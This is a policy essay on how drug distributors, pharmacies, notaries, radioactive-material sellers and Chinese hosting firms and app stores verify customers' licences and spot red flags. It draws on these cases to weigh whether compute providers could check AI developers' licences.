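In 2007 McKesson, one of the largest US drug distributors, shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is about 24 pills a day for every resident. The shipment figure comes from Voice of America's account of *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a House Energy and Commerce Committee report on opioid sales in the state. Truthdig's *Lawmakers Blame W. Va. Opioid Fiasco on Drug Distributors* adds that a Kermit pharmacy ranked 22nd in the United States for hydrocodone received in 2006.

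The distributors replied that they only filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors. A congressman on the committee asked what had become of the distributors' legal responsibility to "know their customer" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018). Most hydrocodone pills were then in Schedule III, so they did not need the special order form for Schedule II drugs. But even if McKesson had made all four certificate checks, a pharmacy with a current registration would have passed them.

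McKesson could tell from the delivery address and the number of pills that something was wrong, without any medical training. A DEA regulation already required distributors to run a system for detecting suspicious orders and to report them to DEA. Suspicious orders include unusually large or frequent ones and ones that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld DEA's position that a distributor must either refuse to ship a suspicious order or investigate until it has dispelled the suspicion. The same year, McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders from pharmacies in several states.

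The distributor was well placed to notice an excessive order before the pills left its warehouse. A doctor knew only about his own patients, and a Kermit pharmacist who was making money from the trade had little reason to complain. DEA could also have noticed, because distributors reported their sales of these drugs to it. The House committee blamed both DEA and the companies.

Each distributor saw only its own shipments, though, so a pharmacy could hide its total by splitting its orders among several. Congress addressed this in 2018 by requiring DEA to let distributors see how many other suppliers a pharmacy had and how much those suppliers sold it in total. Larkfield could likewise hide its total by renting a third of its chips from each of three providers, unless a regulator added up the orders.

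### Patients whom pharmacies turn away

A pharmacist who refuses every doubtful prescription will also refuse some people in pain. At the store in Sanford, a genuine patient the staff didn't know might have come in at noon and been told there was no oxycodone, while a dealer who came in at 8:02 got his pills. The daily limit reduced the number of suspicious prescriptions the store filled, but it didn't improve the store's choice of which ones to fill.

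There are few good counts of how many pain patients pharmacists have wrongly refused. The closest evidence concerns buprenorphine, an opioid prescribed to treat addiction to other opioids. Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) telephoned 921 pharmacies in US counties with many overdose deaths, and about one in five said they would not dispense it. The study doesn't show how often pharmacists refuse painkillers, and some of the pharmacies that refused buprenorphine may have had reasons unrelated to the law. But buprenorphine is a standard treatment, and these pharmacies refused it before seeing a patient.

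After Florida closed many pill mills, patients complained of driving from one pharmacy to the next to get a prescription filled. The state's pharmacy board responded in 2015 with a rule that pharmacists should try to settle doubts about a prescription with the patient and the doctor, rather than start by assuming it is invalid.

Distributors can cause refusals too. Three of the largest, including McKesson, agreed in 2022 to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion and to monitor pharmacies' orders more strictly. In March 2023, *The New York Times* reported that the distributors' limits on orders were leaving some pharmacies short of controlled drugs, including drugs for anxiety and attention disorders, and that the distributors would not tell pharmacists what the limits were. A pharmacy near a cancer clinic may have good reason to order far more painkillers than its neighbours,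 and a limit based only on volume doesn't allow for that.

Like banks that report too much, pharmacies are penalized mostly for being too lenient. The DEA can fine a pharmacy for filling a bad prescription, while a patient the pharmacy wrongly refuses usually goes elsewhere or goes without the drug. A compute provider under similar pressure would probably turn away small and unfamiliar developers first, because each brings in little money and may take as long to check as a large one.

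### The pharmacy chains' recent settlements

In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million to settle claims that it had knowingly filled millions of invalid prescriptions between 2012 and 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*, the company would owe another $50 million if anyone bought it before fiscal year 2032. The private-equity firm Sycamore Partners bought Walgreens in August 2025, which appears to meet the condition.

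The government alleged that Walgreens pressed its pharmacists to work too fast to check prescriptions properly, withheld its data about prescribers from them, and prevented them from warning one another about certain doctors. If so, the company created a visibility gap for its own staff. For seven years, Walgreens must now staff its pharmacies well enough to do the checks and run a system that blocks prescriptions from doctors it knows are writing illegitimate ones.

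Walmart settled similar claims for $50 million in August 2026. DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) reports the allegation that Walmart's pharmacists had sent head office thousands of forms recording prescriptions they had refused to fill. Many of the forms would have helped identify pill mills. But a director on the compliance team wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a far better use of managers' time than analysing them. Walmart must now set up a hotline for reports of illegal dispensing, monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns and have a process for evaluating suspect prescribers.

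No court found Walgreens or Walmart liable. But if the allegations are true, many of their pharmacists could recognise a bad prescription, and the companies failed to use what the pharmacists learned. Similarly, a compute provider's engineers might notice Larkfield exceeding its licence and tell a manager whose bonus depends on Larkfield's order. A red-flag duty would do little good in that case unless the warning reached someone who could stop the order without losing money.

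CVS was the latest to settle, for $315 million in October 2026, without admitting wrongdoing. When the government sued in December 2024, CVS pointed out that the government itself had licensed the doctors who wrote the prescriptions (Fortune, 2024). CVS had lost with much the same argument in Sanford twelve years earlier.

Richer (2026), in *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, reports that CVS also complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". The complaint has some merit. David Brushwood points out in *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of "red flags"* that DEA has never put the phrase "red flags" into a regulation, so pharmacists have to work out the standard from its decisions in individual cases. Brushwood testified for CVS in the Sanford case, where the judge found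 Doering more persuasive, but his point about the regulation is easy to confirm. The vagueness of the standard is a weaker defence against the claim that CVS filled prescriptions from doctors it knew to be running pill mills. A regulator writing a red-flag duty for compute providers could avoid the dispute by listing the main warning signs in the rule itself, starting with an order for more chips than the customer's licence covers.

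## Notaries: one title, two different duties

In Germany a notary is a lawyer, qualified to be a judge, who holds a public office. In many US states a notary can be an 18-year-old shop assistant who has filled in a form and taken an oath. Both put official stamps on property deeds, but the American notary confirms who signed the deed, while the German notary must also examine its legal effect.

### What a US notary confirms

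Each US state has its own notary law. Many follow the *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2018)*, a model written by the Uniform Law Commission, a group of lawyers whom the states appoint. Under this model, a person who has signed a deed normally appears before the notary and declares that the signature is theirs. The notary must determine that the person is who they claim to be and that the signature is theirs. The Kansas Legislature's *Requirements for certain notarial acts* (2024) imposes the same duty in almost the same words.

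A notary who doesn't know the signer can identify them from a passport or driving licence, even one that expired up to three years ago, or from the sworn word of a credible witness. The 2018 version of the model law also allows notaries to do this by video.

A notary may refuse a signer who seems confused or coerced. The Uniform Law Commission explains that the notary has no duty to assess anyone's mental capacity and needs no expertise to refuse. Notaries may also refuse for any other reason that isn't illegal, for example because they work only for their own employer.

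US notaries who are not lawyers may not draft legal documents or give legal advice. They also may not call themselves "notario", because immigrants may come from countries where a notario is a lawyer who does both. A notary can do everything correctly and still stamp a fraudulent deed. The victim can then ask a court to set the deed aside.

### What a German notary must examine

German law requires a notary for some contracts, including sales of land. Under Section 17 of the Notarization Act, the notary must find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal consequences and write the agreement down unambiguously. The notary must also make sure that inexperienced people are not put at a disadvantage.

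According to Lerch's commentary on the Act, *Beurkundungsgesetz, Dienstordnung und Richtlinienempfehlungen der BNotK* (2016), notaries may rely on the facts the parties give them, but must ask about anything important the parties leave out. They need not check the size of a flat, for example, if the buyer wants that particular flat. But they must check legal points the parties may not have thought of, such as whether an agent has authority to sign and whether the seller has the right to sell.

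If the notary doubts that a contract is legally effective but the parties insist on it, the notary records the contract, the warning and the parties' response. Section 4 requires the notary to refuse if the deal recognisably serves an unlawful or dishonest purpose. The Senat für Notarsachen of Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in *Disziplinarverfahren gegen einen Urkundsnotar* (2015) that a recognisable suspicion is enough to require refusal.

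Unlike American notaries, German notaries also need a good reason to refuse, and a customer can challenge the refusal in court. In one case in Bavaria's online law database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court upheld a notary's refusal to record an agreement cancelling an earlier contract. It said the duty to refuse can cover agreements that a party could later undo because of deceit or threats.

German notaries also do the lighter job of only certifying a signature. Section 17 does not apply to that job, and the notary need only check for grounds to refuse. Because the same notary's stamp can follow either service, anyone relying on it has to know which one the customer asked for.

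Italy relies more on a list of forbidden deeds. Its 1913 notary law bars notaries from recording deeds that the law expressly prohibits or that are plainly contrary to public policy or morals. Since 2005 the ban has also covered deeds on which the notary only authenticates the signatures. Italian courts have applied "expressly prohibited" to contracts that would be void from the start, but not to those that one party could later ask a court to annul. Italian notaries therefore have a narrower question to answer than the Bavarian notary did.

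### The same house in Wichita and Nuremberg

Suppose Helen Marsh sells a house for 250,000, in dollars if it stands in Wichita, Kansas, and in euros if it stands in Nuremberg.

In Wichita, Marsh and the buyers sign a purchase contract without a notary. A title company searches the public records for old mortgages and rival owners. Marsh then signs the deed, a notary checks her driving licence and stamps the deed, and the county records it. The notary may spend five minutes on the sale and need not read the deed.

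In Nuremberg, one notary handles most of the sale:

1. The notary looks up the house in the land register and finds that Marsh owns it and that a bank has a mortgage on it.
2. The notary drafts the contract and sends it to both sides. If Marsh were a business selling to consumers, the buyers would normally have to receive the draft two weeks before signing.
3. At the appointment, the notary identifies everyone, reads the contract aloud and explains it.
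4. After the signing, the notary applies for a priority notice in the land register, so that Marsh can't sell the house to someone else in the meantime.
5. Once the notice is in place and the bank has agreed to release its mortgage, the notary tells the buyers to pay, and then applies to register them as owners.

| What goes wrong | The notary in Wichita | The notary in Nuremberg |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor tries to sell Marsh's house | Can catch this, unless the identity papers are convincing | The same |
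| A relative is forcing Marsh to sell | May refuse, but need not look for signs of it | Must find out what Marsh wants, and refuse if the pressure is recognisable |
| Someone signs for a company without authority | Accepts the signer's declaration | Must check the authority |
| The deed leaves out a mortgage | Does not check | Finds it in the land register |
| The buyers misunderstand a clause | May not advise them | Must explain it |
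| Marsh hides a leaking roof | Does not check | Does not check |
| The price is twice what the house is worth | Does not check | Must refuse only if there are other signs of dishonesty |

Other people in Wichita cover some of these risks. The title company should find the mortgage, and title insurance may pay if it doesn't. But Murray (2009), an American law professor, points out in *The Civil Law Advantage in Real Estate Conveyancing* that insurance pays money but can't guarantee that the buyer keeps the house. Murray adds that the title companies and lawyers who handle US sales often mainly represent the lender.

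Even the identity check is useful. Murray describes a series of frauds in England in which impostors sold other people's houses. The lawyer completing the sale often worked for the buyer's bank and had no legal duty to verify the seller's identity.

### Ten flats in Bavaria

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a notary will refuse. *Dienstpflichtverletzungen eines Notars bei der Beurkundung von Kaufverträgen* (2025), a judgment of Bavaria's highest state court (BayObLG), concerns a notary who recorded the resale of ten flats between 2006 and 2008. In September 2006 a dealer bought one of them, with a parking space, for €65,000. Thirteen days later, the same notary recorded a new buyer's offer to pay the dealer €120,000 for it.

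The buyer could not keep up the loan payments and sued the dealer. A court found the price extortionate and ordered the dealer to take the flat back and refund the €120,000, but by then the dealer was insolvent. The buyer also sued the notary and settled for €16,000. Another buyer, who had paid €124,000 for a flat that the dealer had bought less than a month earlier for €62,500, settled with the notary for €18,214.

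A notary doesn't have to refuse every overpriced sale. Unless the price is so unfair that the contract is void, the court looks for further signs of dishonesty, such as a very steep markup, a quick resale and obviously inexperienced buyers. Recognising these signs takes little legal knowledge, but it requires knowing what the dealer paid. In eight of the ten cases, the notary or the notary's deputy had also recorded the dealer's purchase, so the office had both prices in its files.

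The court found that the notary had deliberately recorded dishonest deals in eight cases. The state had asked for the notary's removal from the profession, but the court ordered removal only from that post, as a warning. The judgment came in April 2025, more than twelve years after the complaint that started the proceedings.

### Why German notaries can review contracts

Germany's *Federal Code for Notaries*, in LawEuro's translation of the 2017 text, requires every notary to have the legal qualification of a judge. Full-time notaries normally also spend three years as trainees. In some regions, practising lawyers also serve as notaries. They need at least five years in practice and must pass an oral examination and four five-hour written papers. By comparison, the exam in the US model law is optional and covers only the rules and ethics of notarial work.

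Notaries also have settled law to apply. They can look up whether a contract needs a certain form or whether a clause is void, and they must keep up with court decisions and the standard commentaries. Even so, Lerch complains that courts tend to find afterwards that a notary should have given a further warning. A reviewer of AI safety cases would be at least as likely to be judged in hindsight.

The state appoints only as many notaries as it thinks the public needs, and a statute sets their fees according to the value of the deal. Customers therefore can't bargain for a cheaper, less careful review, and a notary with a secure income can probably afford to lose a client. But customers can still choose their notary, and a dealer who sells many flats is a valuable client. The Bavarian case suggests that fixed fees don't remove the temptation to please such clients.

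Notaries are personally liable for breaches of duty and must carry insurance. If the breach was only negligent, the victim usually has to try to recover from others first, but the notary is still liable if those others, like the flat dealer, can't pay. Notaries also face discipline even when nobody can prove a loss. In a Bavarian case (Gesetze Bayern, 2021), a notary received a reprimand and a €50,000 fine for a long list of breaches, 54 of which concerned the rule that gives consumers time to study a contract before signing.

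A German notary must be impartial and represents neither side. Gaupp, in a paper posted on the website of the German notaries' chamber, explains that the rules protect both the notary's neutrality and the appearance of it.

### What this review costs

In December 2007 the European Commission published a study, led by University of Bremen researchers, of the legal work involved in property sales in 21 EU countries. EUbusiness' *EU conveyancing services market* reported that consumers in less regulated systems had more choice and paid less on average, with no loss in quality. The Law Gazette, an English lawyers' magazine, reported that the study found a correlation between heavier regulation and higher fees. The correlation can't show that regulation raised the fees, because the countries also differ in their property law and land registers.

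Europe's notaries had commissioned a rival study. *Real Estate Conveyancing in 5 European Union Member States* (Murray, 2007) compared Estonia, France, Germany, England and Sweden, with two US jurisdictions as outside examples. Murray concluded that buyers and sellers of cheap and average homes mostly got the best value from notaries. Estonia was cheapest for sales of up to €500,000, and Germany was slightly more expensive. For very expensive homes, England and the United States compared better, because notaries' fees rise with the price while the work hardly changes.

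The two studies disagreed about Sweden, where estate agents do the legal work within their commission. Murray argued that many Swedes pay for an agent only because they need someone to transfer the property, and estimated that hidden cost. For example, if agents handled 95 of every 100 sales in Sweden and 60 elsewhere, and charged €8,000 per sale, the extra 35 commissions would come to €280,000, or €2,800 for each of the 100 sales. Using real figures, Murray got a cost roughly in line with those in other EU countries. The estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Swedes would otherwise use agents only as often as other Europeans do.

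The sponsors of both studies had a stake in the findings, since the Commission wanted more competition and the notaries wanted to keep their monopoly. In *Competition in Professional Services Markets*, Van den Bergh and Montangie examined reforms in England and the Netherlands and found that deregulation did not guarantee lower prices. They also thought the Dutch experience justified concern about quality and notaries' integrity. In *Regulating the conveyancing services market*, Arruñada criticised the 2007 study for concentrating on how to regulate the professionals, when a good land register would make much of their work unnecessary.

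The price comparisons are now almost twenty years old and predate much of the move to electronic registers, so they are a poor guide to current costs. They also can't measure how many bad deals notaries prevent, because sales abandoned after a notary's warning leave few records.

### Apostilles

Suppose Marsh lives in Wichita, owns a house in Nuremberg and wants her brother in Germany to sell it for her. She signs a power of attorney before a Kansas notary. A notary in Nuremberg cannot easily tell whether the Kansas notary really is one, so the Kansas secretary of state attaches a certificate called an apostille.

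More than 120 countries accept apostilles under a 1961 Hague treaty. An apostille certifies the authenticity of an official's signature, the capacity in which the official signed, and the identity of any seal or stamp. Here the official is the Kansas notary, so the apostille doesn't directly certify even Marsh's signature. The notary in Nuremberg still has to read the power of attorney and decide whether it allows the brother to sell the house.

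The treaty requires each issuing authority to keep a register of its apostilles and to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate matches its entry. Many authorities now offer this online, so the notary in Nuremberg can check a certificate by entering its number and date. If the register confirms only those details, the notary can't tell from it whether someone has moved a genuine apostille to another document. Some registers also show an image of the original document, which would let the notary spot the switch.

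Even a perfect register would not show whether the document was true. If Larkfield's chief executive signed a statement that Heron was harmless, a Kansas notary could properly confirm the signature, and the state could properly issue an apostille. A compute provider in Germany could verify the certificate in a minute and still not know whether Heron was harmless. A register of compute licences would therefore need to record what the regulator had examined, as well as who had signed the licence.

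### Which of these conditions a compute provider has

A compute provider could easily do what the Kansas notary does, or look up a certificate in a register, but it lacks most of the conditions that support the German notary's review. Its engineers need no qualification in AI safety, and there is no settled body of rules they could learn. There are few large providers because data centres are expensive, not because a state has selected them for their judgment.

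Providers also negotiate their prices, and refusing a customer costs them far more than it costs a notary. Murray put an Italian notary's fee on a €100,000 sale at between €893 and about €1,500, which is roughly what the notary loses by refusing the sale. Refusing Larkfield would cost its provider $84 million in sales. A law could make providers liable for bad reviews and require them to insure against the claims, but insurers would struggle to price a risk that specialists can't agree how to measure.

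Impartiality would be the hardest condition for a provider to meet, even one that neither owns part of Larkfield nor competes with it. The US model law bars notaries from acting on documents to which they are a party, even when they only check signatures. A provider reviewing Larkfield's safety case would have a similar conflict of interest, because it would be deciding whether its own sale to Larkfield could go ahead.

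## Sellers of radioactive material: when the licence is forged

Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive material, and construction companies use gauges that contain small amounts of it. Someone could also use it in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. A US company that sells radioactive material must therefore check the buyer's licence before shipping. This is probably the existing check most similar to the one a compute provider would make on a developer's licence. Government investigators have got past it in three undercover tests.

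The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issues some of these licences, and most states issue their own under agreements with the NRC. About 2,700 active licences were issued by the NRC and about 20,000 by the states (NRC, 2026), so a seller may see licences from dozens of offices.

### What the seller has to verify

The federal rule *Transfer of byproduct material* (10 CFR 30.41) requires the seller to verify that the buyer's licence covers the "type, form, and quantity" of the material ordered. If a licence allows one sealed capsule of a substance and the buyer orders two, or orders the same substance as a liquid, the seller should refuse, even if nobody at the company could explain why a liquid needs different precautions.

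The rule accepts five ways of verifying:

1. The seller has a current copy of the buyer's licence and reads it.
2. The buyer certifies in writing that its licence covers the order, giving the licence number, the issuing agency and the expiry date.
3. In an emergency, the buyer certifies this orally and confirms it in writing within 10 days.
4. The seller uses information that a reporting service has compiled from regulators' official records.
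5. The seller asks NRC or the state agency to confirm the licence, and records the answer.

The seller contacts the regulator only under the fifth method. It may use this method when the other four are not readily available, or when it wants to check that what it has been told is correct and up to date. Under the first three, everything the seller sees may come from the buyer. The fourth uses second-hand information from official records, and NRC now considers it obsolete.

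The rule's wording dates from 1978. NRC officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that many sellers of smaller quantities comply by keeping a copy of the buyer's licence. A seller can't tell from a paper copy whether anyone has altered it, as drug suppliers can with the digital certificates they check.

### Three undercover tests

The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of radioactive material into five categories, based on the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it. Category 3 covers one to ten times that amount, category 2 covers ten to 1,000 times, and category 1 covers 1,000 times or more. Smaller amounts, in categories 4 and 5, are unlikely to cause permanent injury.

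*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes GAO's first test. Investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper, and applied to NRC for one licence and to a state for the other. The state's examiner said she would visit before issuing a licence, so the investigators withdrew that application because they had no office to show her. NRC's examiner telephoned instead, and asked the company to certify that it would return its machines to its office between construction jobs. The investigators faxed the certification and received a genuine licence about four weeks after applying.

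The investigators then altered the licence so that it seemed to allow unlimited quantities, and sent it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as the investigators had asked for, at a volume discount. The two orders together would have reached category 3, but the investigators did not complete them. One supplier said it compared orders with the maximum on the customer's licence, as the rule requires, but did not check the licence with NRC.

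The NRC temporarily suspended its licensing and tightened its vetting. From 2008 it told examiners to stop presuming applicants were honest and to visit every applicant they did not already know, and it soon required states to do the same. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test, in which investigators applied for three licences in 2015. They rented an empty unit for each company and did nothing to make it look like a working business, so a careful examiner who visited should have rejected the application.

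One of the three regulators asked for a state business licence, which the company couldn't produce, and reported the next day that it couldn't verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which the investigators had made up. The second wanted to see a secure storage container and warning signs in place first. The third regulator's official accepted promises that the company would build its facilities and hire staff later, and handed over a licence at the end of the visit.

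It would have been hard to predict which office would fail. The one that issued the licence used a longer and more detailed application form than the others, and the NRC had rated it satisfactory in every area at its latest review. One of the offices that refused had recently been under closer NRC supervision because of problems with its licensing staff.

The licence allowed the company one source (a capsule of radioactive material) just below the category 2 threshold, and a vendor agreed to sell it one. The investigators then altered the licence, and a second vendor agreed to sell them another, which would have brought the total to category 2. White (2016), an NRC health physicist, stressed that GAO had obtained a licence in only one of three attempts, but acknowledged that it could have received twice the authorised quantity through the orders.

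If the first vendor had called the state, the state would have confirmed the licence, because the state had issued it. If the second vendor had called, it would probably have found out that the licence had been altered.

In the third test, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that they sent it to two US vendors, and both shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators inspected each package on delivery and refused it, so the material never left the control of the shipper or vendor. The forgery worked because neither vendor was required to check it with the regulators.

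A foreign vendor did ask the state agency about the licence, and the agency recognised the forgery and told the FBI. GAO points out that no US regulation required the vendor to ask and that asking was against its financial interest.

The tests involved too few sellers to show how often a false licence would work. But American sellers accepted an altered or forged licence five times across the three tests, and the only seller reported to have contacted the issuer discovered the fraud.

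### The online check for larger quantities

Under NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities*, the seller must confirm the buyer's licence through NRC's online License Verification System or with the office that issued it, rather than rely on a copy.

The system opened in 2013 and draws on two databases, one of licences and one that tracks category 1 and 2 sources from manufacture to disposal. It shows the seller whether the licence is valid, whether it covers the material, and whether the buyer already has more than its licence allows. If the buyer is over its limit, the seller gets a message to contact the regulator.

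NRC officials told GAO that licences are too complex for the system to be fully automated, because a program would have to work out how much more each buyer may acquire. Sellers also have until the end of the next business day to record a sale, so the system's figures can be slightly out of date.

In an emergency, if the system is down and the seller can't reach the regulator, the seller may rely on the buyer's written certification but must confirm it by the end of the next business day. The material could be gone by then. A compute provider would risk less with a similar exception, because it could still cut the customer off the next day.

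Because of these stricter checks, GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in its third test, so the test gives no direct evidence of how well the checks work. The checks also don't help much with category 3. In 2022, 30 of the 39 states that then issued their own licences did not enter their category 3 licences in the database, so a careful seller would have had to call the state to verify one.

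### The rule that NRC did not adopt

In 2009 the NRC's staff recommended tracking category 3 sources as well, judging that better control of them justified the extra burden. The agency's commissioners split two to two, so the proposal failed.

GAO recommended in 2016 that sellers confirm every category 3 licence with the regulator. NRC's commissioners told their staff in December 2021 to write such a rule, and the staff submitted a draft a year later in *Proposed Rule* (Dorman, 2022). The rule would have required sellers to check each licence through the online system or with the office that issued it. But in March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision" (Federal Register, 2024), and NRC dropped the rule.

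NRC and GAO agreed in 2022 that sellers should confirm these licences, but disagreed about the urgency. GAO wanted an immediate order. NRC replied that GAO had considered the consequences of a dirty bomb but not its likelihood, and that regulators also had to weigh how extra security would affect useful work done with radioactive material.

NRC and GAO also measured the harm differently. NRC counted prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which are unlikely even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO included evacuation and clean-up, and estimated that a category 3 dirty bomb could cause hundreds of deaths during evacuations and billions of dollars in losses. It cited a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity but cost $156 million.

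NRC was right that likelihood matters, but its argument is weaker against a phone call than it would be against an expensive measure. If confirming a licence cost the seller and the regulator a combined $50, and there were 10,000 category 3 sales a year, the checks would cost $500,000 a year. They would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss the size of the Washington accident every 300 years.

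In a later report, also called *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring central tracking and stronger verification for category 3 material. By June 2024 NRC had stopped nearly all work on GAO's outstanding recommendations.

Since then NRC has concentrated on making its rules less burdensome, following a presidential order of May 2025. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes, for example, to drop the weekly check that category 2 material is still where it should be. The proposal would not change the duty to confirm a buyer's licence.

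A second proposal, from May 2026, could affect how much a licence proves. For some low-risk uses, including portable gauges, a company could register, pay a fee and certify that it understands the requirements instead of applying for an individual licence. NRC argues that the individual licences for these uses are already nearly identical. It would limit how much material each company could hold and would inspect these companies as it does now. It expects the whole proposal to save industry, the states and itself about $3 million.

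The fake company of 2007 applied for machines of roughly this kind and got its licence because nobody visited it. If the NRC registered unknown companies without visiting them, a seller that checked a registration would learn only that the buyer had filled in the form and paid the fee. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists both proposals for completion by 31 March 2027.

### What the issuer can and cannot confirm

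| What is wrong | If the seller reads the buyer's copy | If the seller asks the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| The licence is a forgery | Misses it if the forgery looks convincing | Finds that no such licence exists |
| Someone has altered a genuine licence | Misses it if the alteration looks convincing | Finds it by comparing the terms |
| The regulator licensed a sham company | Misses it | Misses it, because the licence is genuine |
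| The buyer already has all that its licence allows | Misses it | Finds it only if the issuer keeps track of what the buyer has |

None of these checks requires the seller to know anything about radiation safety. A compute provider could likewise ask the regulator and learn that Larkfield's licence was forged, without knowing anything about viruses. Asking would take almost no effort, but a salesperson who wanted Larkfield's order might prefer not to, so a rule would have to require it.

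Asking the regulator would not help if it had licensed Larkfield carelessly, and carelessness would be harder to detect in an AI regulator than in a nuclear one. GAO could test the nuclear regulators with an empty room because everyone agrees that an empty room is unsuitable for keeping radioactive material. To test an AI regulator, investigators would need a safety case that was just as obviously bad.

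They could submit one with an obvious error, such as a claim that Heron had scored 34% when the attached results showed 61%. A regulator that missed the error would clearly not have read the file carefully, but catching it would not show that the regulator could judge whether the test was good.

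## Chinese hosting companies and app stores that check government filings

In mainland China, companies that host websites must check that a site has a filing number from the industry ministry before serving it, and they already do this for millions of sites. Since 2023, app stores have had a similar duty for apps that generate text, images or speech with AI.

### Putting a website online

The filing system began with the State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), a regulation on internet services from China's cabinet. It requires commercial websites to have a licence, while non-commercial ones need only a filing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Administrative Measures for the Filing of Non-Commercial Internet Information Services* (2024) forbids hosts from serving unfiled sites. It also lets a site's owner file through the host, unless the host "knows or ought to know"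 that the owner's details are false.

Suppose a tea shop in Hangzhou wants a website that lists its teas and opening hours. If it rents a server from Alibaba Cloud, one of China's largest cloud companies, the steps in Alibaba Cloud's *ICP filing process* and its companion guides are roughly these:

1. The owner registers a domain name for the shop, proves her identity to the registrar and rents a server in mainland China. If this is the shop's first filing, the site has to stay offline until the filing is complete.
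2. She enters details of the shop, the site and the server, and uploads photographs of her papers. She also goes through facial recognition.
3. Alibaba's staff check the application, usually within one or two working days, and send back papers that are unclear or out of date. If the site covered medicines or news, she would also need another authority's approval, and the staff would check the approval number she had typed against the certificate.
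4. The ministry texts her a code, which she enters on its website with her phone number and the last six digits of her identity number.
5. The provincial communications administration takes up to 20 working days to decide. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Step 4*, it checks that her details agree with official records, that the domain belongs to the shop, and that the site's content fits the type of filing.
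6. The administration issues a filing number. The owner connects the domain to the server and shows the number at the foot of the home page, with a link to the ministry's register. Within 30 days she must also file with the police.

Alibaba gets the result from the authority, so the owner doesn't have to provide a certificate. A forged document like those that fooled sellers of radioactive material would therefore be of little use to the owner.

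The filing is also tied to the host. If the shop had filed through another company and then moved its site to Alibaba, its number would still be genuine, but the shop would have to add the filing to Alibaba's system. Alibaba Cloud's *What is an ICP filing* says the company's monitoring system suspends a site until this is done. Another host, UCloud, announced similar restrictions in its *Announcement on access restriction for registered but not connected records*.

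After a site opens, the provincial administration reviews its filing every year. Alibaba Cloud's *Modify an ICP filing* explains what customers should do if a later inspection finds a problem with the domain, the filing details or the record of where the site is hosted. If the authority closes a site, the host must cut it off immediately.

Unlike a compute licence, the filing doesn't limit how much computing power the customer may use. Alibaba manages filings by domain or app, so the tea shop could rent one server or a thousand under the same filing number. It could also avoid filing by renting a server in Hong Kong, where the rule doesn't apply. Larkfield might likewise look for chips in a country that required no licence.

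### False numbers and borrowed ones

A filing number is better evidence of who runs a site than of what the site does. The ministry's rules require the provincial administration to accept an application if the papers are complete, and a tea shop could start offering gambling on its site the day after approval. The host could notice the change later, but the filing number would stay the same.

Applicants at Alibaba Cloud sign a commitment listing violations that can get a site closed and its owner blacklisted, including giving false information about the owner, running a different service from the one in the filing, and trading domain names. People have a reason to trade domains that already have a filing, since buying one could save the wait for a new filing. The warnings suggest that such abuses happen, but there seems to be no published figure for how often hosts accept a false or borrowed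 filing number.

A host that serves an unfiled site, or helps file details it should know are false, faces a fine of only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. A fine that small wouldn't discourage a provider from taking Larkfield's $84 million order. Chinese hosts probably worry more about the ministry than about the fine, because they need its permission to do business.

### App stores and the missing chatbots

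In November 2022, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and two ministries issued rules on "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), require app stores to check a service's security assessment and filing. If the service breaks state rules, the store must respond, for example by refusing to list the app, suspending it or removing it.

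Most of this is a credential check, but stores must also check "other such situations", which leaves them to guess what else the regulator wants. Security assessments do not always come from an independent expert, because the provisions let companies that offer tools for generating faces or voices either assess the tools themselves or hire a professional body.

Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), app stores must now also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check the developer's paperwork on labeling that content. When developers submit apps to its store, Huawei refers them to four government documents and its own explanation of security assessment reports.

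The best-known removals came at the start of August 2023, two weeks before new rules on generative AI took effect. Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store, the *South China Morning Post* reported. Apple told at least one developer that its app was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the permits it needed in China.

Apple needed to know only that an app used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had no permit. Many of these apps were easy to recognise because they advertised the connection. But an app could claim to use an approved Chinese model and secretly send its users' questions to ChatGPT. The store can examine the app, but the model runs on a server elsewhere, so even an expert reviewer could miss the deception.

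Apple's position was unclear in September 2023, when CAC published a list of 26 app stores that had filed their business details. Apple's was not among them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Enforces New Filing Rules on Smartphone App Stores*. Reuters reported soon afterwards that Apple had begun asking developers of new apps for proof of a government filing. Apple now also files its own AI services. In November 2026, Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the filing for Apple Intelligence had been extended to iPads and laptops.

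### How CAC tests a chatbot

A company must file with the CAC if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers the usual public chatbots and image generators, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. If an app only calls a model that has already completed that filing, its developer registers with a local CAC office instead.

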